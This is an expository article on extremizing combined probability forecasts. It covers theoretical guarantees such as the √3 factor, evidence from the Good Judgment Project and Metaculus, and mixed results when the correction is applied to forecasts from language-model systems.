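Someone with no past questions to learn from needs a factor that works tolerably well whatever evidence the forecasters have. Neyman and Roughgarden looked for the one with the best worst case. They start from the expected squared error of always reporting the base rate, and ask how much of the possible reduction a rule achieves. The full reduction is what someone with all the forecasters' evidence could achieve. For k forecasters, their rule moves the mean forecast away from a known base rate by a factor of

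d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1)

This is 1.29 for two forecasters, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3 as the group grows.

The factor √3 is a compromise between k, which can be right for forecasters with independent evidence, and 1, which is right for forecasters who share all their evidence. Its exact value comes from the last step of the proof. For a large group, a factor d achieves at least (2d − d²/(4c))/k of the possible reduction, for any positive c such that c + 1/(4c) is at most 2/d. This guarantee is highest, at about 2.6/k, when c = √3/2 and d = √3.

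For five forecasters, the rule guarantees 41% of the possible reduction, compared with 34% for the plain mean. No method can guarantee more than 36% without using the base rate.

The guarantee requires a condition called projective substitutes, a form of diminishing returns to evidence. It concerns how well one group of forecasters can predict what another would conclude from its pooled evidence. For any two groups, the expected error of this prediction must not increase when both groups learn one more forecaster's evidence. The condition is plausible when forecasters have similar kinds of evidence, but it fails when separate clues are useful only in combination.

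The theorem is about expected values, and a probability is the expected value of an outcome that is 1 or 0. The theorem therefore covers corrections that multiply a probability's distance from the base rate by a constant. With a base rate of 50%, the five forecasters' mean of 74% is 24 points above it, and multiplying that distance by 1.53 gives 86.7%. With a base rate of 20%, the same rule gives 102.6%, which must be capped at 100%. The cap cannot increase the squared error, so the guarantee still holds.

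The guarantee for √3 does not extend to log odds. The proof needs each forecast to be the expected value of the quantity in question, and the log odds of a forecast are not the expected log odds of the outcome, which are infinite. Multiplying mean log odds by √3, as some AI forecasters do, may still be reasonable, and √3 lies within the range of factors that worked best in the data of Satopää and colleagues.

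*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives a guarantee for log odds, but only for two experts. In its model, the event has one of two possible probabilities, depending on a hidden state, and the experts' evidence is independent given that state. The person combining the forecasts knows neither the two probabilities nor the base rate. The paper's rule multiplies each expert's log odds by 0.585 and adds the results, which is equivalent to extremizing the mean log odds by a factor of 1.17. In the worst case, the rule's expected Brier score is 0.0255 worse than that of someone who knows the whole set-up and sees all the evidence. The plain average can be 0.0625 worse, and no rule can guarantee a gap below 0.0234.

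The factor is small because it has to allow for any base rate. In one of their examples, the base rate is 80% and both experts say 8/9, or about 89%. The correct combination is 94.1%, but a factor of 2 gives 98.5% because it counts the base rate twice. A factor of 1.17 gives 91.9%. Chen and colleagues show that if the experts' evidence can be related in any way, no rule has a better worst case than always answering 50%.

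### Asking forecasters for more than a forecast

Neyman and Roughgarden needed projective substitutes because ordinary diminishing returns are too weak an assumption. Diminishing returns means that each forecaster's evidence reduces the expected error by no more when others' evidence is already known than when it is not. Under this assumption alone, reporting the forecast of one of the k forecasters, chosen at random, achieves at least 1/k of the possible reduction in error. They proved that no rule can guarantee more, even with a known base rate.

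In the proof, k experts hold pieces of a secret that determines the answer. A number r between 1 and k is drawn at random and announced. Any r experts can work out the secret by pooling their pieces, but any smaller group learns nothing. A group of m experts can therefore work it out with probability m/k, and each additional expert adds the same amount, so returns never increase. But unless r is 1, each expert alone can only report the base rate, and no average or extremizing factor can recover the secret from those reports.

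In December 2025 Frongillo and colleagues proposed getting around such limits by asking forecasters further questions, including what they expect others to say. In one of their examples, experts estimate the sum of several independent signals, all with mean zero and the same variance. Each expert sees one private signal and one signal that everyone shares, and reports the sum of the two. With 20 experts, even the best combination of the forecasts removes only 18% of the expected squared error.

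Asking an expert to predict a colleague's forecast solves the problem. She knows the shared signal and expects the colleague's private signal to be zero, so her prediction equals the shared signal. Suppose three experts report 3, 1 and 5, and one of them predicts that another will say 2. Subtracting 2 from each report gives private signals of 1, −1 and 3. Adding these to the shared signal gives the true total of 5, while the average of the reports is 3.

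Frongillo and colleagues extend this to any pattern of overlap among independent signals that add up to the answer. With n experts, n suitable questions are always enough to recover the best possible estimate. With only d questions, the worst-case error is a fraction 1 − d/n of the error that pooling all the evidence would remove. Experts could find some questions hard to answer because they concern beliefs about what many other people believe. The method also requires experts to know how everyone's evidence is distributed. Its results apply to sums of signals, so they do not directly cover the probability of a yes-or-no event.

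## Whether extremizing has improved real forecasts

Much of the evidence on human forecasters comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in September 2011. Five university-based groups recruited people to forecast world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. Each group combined its recruits' forecasts, and the groups competed on accuracy. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, produced the best forecasts in each of the first two years.

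### The Good Judgment Project

In the project's first year, Ungar, Mellors and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,000 forecasters to different kinds of training and different ways of working (*The Good Judgment Project*, 2012). Some worked alone, some worked alone but saw others' predictions, some traded in a prediction market, and some joined teams of 15 to 20 who explained their forecasts to one another.

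The researchers then tried three adjustments to the average forecast. They gave more weight to people who did well on tests of intelligence, numeracy and political knowledge. They discounted old forecasts, so that their influence faded over a couple of days. And they extremized the result with a strength of 3 to 4, where 1 changes nothing. An extremizing factor of 3 would move a forecast of 70% to 93%. Extremizing helped most and weighting by test results helped least.

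Extremizing the average forecast worked much better than extremizing each forecast and then averaging, partly because individual forecasts of 0% and 100% have infinite log odds. The median was a close second to the extremized average. A median removes much of the effect of lopsided random error but none of the caution due to missing evidence, so this result suggests that random error caused a large part of the average's underconfidence.

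Ungar and colleagues do not describe testing their tuned settings on a separate set of questions, though they found that the results depended little on the exact values. Powell and colleagues provide a cleaner estimate. In their cross-validated test on the project's questions, described in the previous section, extremizing cut the mean Brier score by 38%.

The project's success also owed much to its forecasters. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report that the best algorithm used all three adjustments, but do not separate their effects. They do show how much individual forecasts improved before anyone combined them. In the second year, untrained people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.39 in the middle two weeks of a question. Trained people in teams scored 0.28. The "superforecasters", the top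 2% from the first year, scored 0.19 in teams of their own. These scores sum over all the outcomes of a question, so they are about twice what they would be on the scale used for the other scores given here.

Individual forecasters were overconfident, even the superforecasters. Soon after a question opened, events that people called certain happened only about 70% of the time. This seems to contradict Ungar and colleagues, who justified their correction partly by arguing that individual forecasts were too close to 50%. Random error can make individuals overconfident and their average underconfident. It makes some forecasts too extreme, so events that people call near-certain happen less often than they predict, but it also pulls the average toward 50% on questions where the evidence is strong.

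### When forecasters see each other's numbers

Forecasters who share information should need less extremizing, because their evidence overlaps more. But Ungar and colleagues' teams still benefited from the three adjustments together, going from worse than the prediction markets to better.

The gain from extremizing was smaller on Metaculus, a website where forecasters can see the community's forecast. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla (2021) compared aggregation methods on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions. All the methods in the table give more weight to recent forecasts.

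| Method | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Mean of log odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Mean of log odds, factor 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

Sevilla chose the factor of 1.55 to suit these same questions, so its score overstates how well it would do on others. The next row is a fairer test, because Neyman and Roughgarden's formula sets the factor from the number of forecasters alone. The formula improved the Brier score of the mean log odds by about 4%. Discounting old forecasts helped more, improving the score of the mean log odds from 0.130 to 0.116.

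The last row uses the share of questions that resolved yes, 36%, as the base rate. Its good score fits the theory that corrections for missing evidence should move forecasts away from the base rate. But Sevilla could calculate that rate only after the questions had resolved. The method would perform equally well on new questions only if about the same share of them resolved yes.

Extremizing kept only a marginal advantage over the median and the plain mean of log odds in a rolling test on about 200 Metaculus questions. The test always used the extremizing factor that had worked best on the previous 100 questions. A fitted factor can go out of date if forecasters learn from their track record and become more confident.

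In a reply to Sevilla's post, Neyman, who co-developed the formula, suspected that the right factor is smaller when forecasts are close together, because the forecasters then probably share more of their information. Neyman also told Sevilla that the factor should ideally be estimated from data, with the theory only as guidance.

### Mixed results with AI forecasters

Researchers have recently tested extremizing on forecasts by large language models. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which ten AI agents search the news independently and each give a probability. A supervisor agent then runs further searches to settle their disagreements, and the system extremizes the resulting probability by multiplying its log odds by √3.

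They tested it on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes questions from prediction markets and public data sets.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten agents | 0.1140 |
| Ten agents with supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Mean log odds of ten agents, times √3 | 0.1085 |
| Full system, with supervisor and √3 | 0.1076 |
| Median of human superforecasters | 0.1110 |

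The correction moved the AI system from slightly behind the superforecasters to slightly ahead, although the final difference is too small to be statistically meaningful. Extremizing without the supervisor improved the score by about 0.0055, a little under 5%. Extremizing would also have improved the superforecasters' median, with 1.72 as the best factor. Even with that factor, chosen in hindsight, the median scored slightly worse than the AI system.

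Alur and colleagues think the correction works because language models hedge. For example, a model may give a probability of 60% when the evidence warrants 85%. They suspect that this hedging comes from training on human ratings of the models' answers.

A year later, the same factor made forecasts worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied it to GPT-5.1's forecasts on 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions. The model could search the web, and each forecast came from a single run. The correction raised the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542, though they do not report whether this difference is statistically significant. Averaging ten runs per question, without the correction, lowered the score to 0.1417.

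Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, fitted Platt scaling to the combined forecasts of a system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro and found no clear overall gain on 400 ForecastBench questions. Murphy also tried a rule that could move the mean log odds toward 50% but not away from it. The best setting in cross-validation was no movement, so there was no sign that these forecasts were overconfident either.

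In an earlier test with another model, Kimi K2.5, Platt scaling produced small gains. On an index where 100 is perfect and always forecasting 50% scores 50, the gain was 1.5 points when the model was not given the market's forecast and 0.7 when it was. Murphy attributes the smaller gain to the market's forecast already being very informative, which leaves less to correct.

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) estimated the correction from data. They combined pairs of models by weighting each model's log odds, fitting the weights on half the questions and testing them on the other half. The two weights don't have to add up to 1, and their sum acts as an extremizing factor. The researchers compared 1,121 pairs, drawn from 70 models in 16 overlapping groups.

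For the best pair in each group, the sum ranged from 0.76 to 1.58. It was above 1 in nine groups and below 1 in seven, so some pairs needed extremizing and others needed the opposite. None needed as much as √3. In a second comparison, of nine groups that shared at least 4,000 questions, every sum was between 0.65 and 0.85. The researchers picked these pairs by their test scores, so other pairs may differ.

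Peng and colleagues also tried Chen and colleagues' fixed rule, with a setting equivalent to a factor of 1.12. Even this mild correction did slightly worse than the plain mean of log odds, matching or beating both models in 605 of the 1,121 pairs, compared with 689 for the plain mean.

### What might explain the difference

None of these studies varied the possible causes one at a time, so the explanations here are inferences.

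One likely cause is random error, which extremizing magnifies if averaging has not already reduced it. Yuan and colleagues corrected single runs, while Alur and colleagues corrected a combination of ten. Yuan and colleagues' runs also seem to have varied more. Averaging ten of them improved the Brier score by 0.0100, compared with 0.0042 for Alur and colleagues' AIA Forecaster. By the identity in the first section, this improvement roughly equals the mean squared distance of the runs from their average, so a typical run was about 10 percentage points from the average in the first study and 6.5 in the second.

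This error also appeared when GPT-5.1 forecast an event and its opposite separately. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but their sum was typically off by about 22 points. Extremizing increased the typical gap to 27 points, while averaging ten runs reduced it to 11. Extremizing the average of the ten runs would be an informative test, but Yuan and colleagues do not report it.

Random error can't explain everything, because many of Peng and colleagues' pairs needed an inward correction even after combining two models. Some models may be overconfident while others are underconfident, and some may also give probabilities that are consistently too high. When Peng and colleagues weighted probabilities instead of log odds, the weights of the best pairs in the nine larger groups added up to between 0.66 and 0.79, so the fitted rule lowered the combined forecasts by a fifth to a third.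 Platt scaling with a negative intercept can make this kind of correction, but an extremizing factor can't.

The gap between the mean and the median suggests that human and AI forecasts need correcting for different reasons. On the 498 questions in Alur and colleagues' study, the median of a public survey scored 0.145 and the mean 0.159. For superforecasters the scores were 0.111 and 0.112, and for the ten AI agents both were 0.114. Lopsided random error was therefore probably a large problem for the public and a small one for the others. Extremizing still improved the agents' forecasts, which fits the idea that the model's probabilities were too close to 50% in every run.

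The kind of question probably matters as well. Ungar and colleagues contrast exchange rates, where experts do no better on average than readers of the financial press, with rigged elections in obscure countries, where somebody knows the answer but most people do not. Forecasters have much more to learn from one another about the elections, so their average needs a larger correction. This may partly explain why the Good Judgment Project's geopolitical questions needed such large factors.

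### How to judge a correction

A calibration curve shows whether a correction is needed. It plots how often events happened against the average forecast for each group of past combined forecasts with similar probabilities. If events happened more often than forecast above 50% and less often below it, an extremizing factor should help. If they happened less often than forecast on both sides of 50%, the forecasts need an intercept.

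In a small set of questions, forecasts can look underconfident by chance. If 100 independent events each have a true chance of 80%, the share that happens has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the forecasts were 80% and 84% of the events happened, that would therefore be weak evidence of underconfidence, while 94% would be strong evidence.

Ideally, a correction should be tested on later questions as well as cross-validated. All forecasts about the same event should go into either the fitting set or the test set, because otherwise the correction is partly tested on outcomes it was fitted to. Even a properly fitted correction may not transfer well to other questions. When Alur and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on a different set of questions, the Brier score was 0.1104, compared with 0.1071 when they fitted it on other questions from the same benchmark. The uncorrected score was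 0.1140, so fitting on the different set gave only about half the improvement.

A test of extremizing should compare the extremized average with the uncorrected average on the same questions, and preferably with the median too. Murphy found that differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in scores. Comparing two methods question by question removes most of that variation, which makes a small improvement easier to detect.

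### The cost of a needless correction

Suppose a combined forecast is 80%, and extremizing it by a factor of 2 would raise it to 94%. The table shows the expected score of each forecast if the true probability is 80% and if it is 94%.

| True chance | Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 94% | 0.180 | 0.62 |
| 94% | 80% | 0.075 | 0.30 |
| 94% | 94% | 0.055 | 0.22 |

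A needless correction worsens the Brier score by 0.020, the same amount as failing to make a necessary one. The needless correction worsens the log score by 0.115, compared with 0.081 for failing to make a necessary one, because the log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

Someone who thinks the two possibilities equally likely gets the best expected score under both scoring rules by forecasting 87%, which is halfway between them and corresponds to an extremizing factor of about 1.4.
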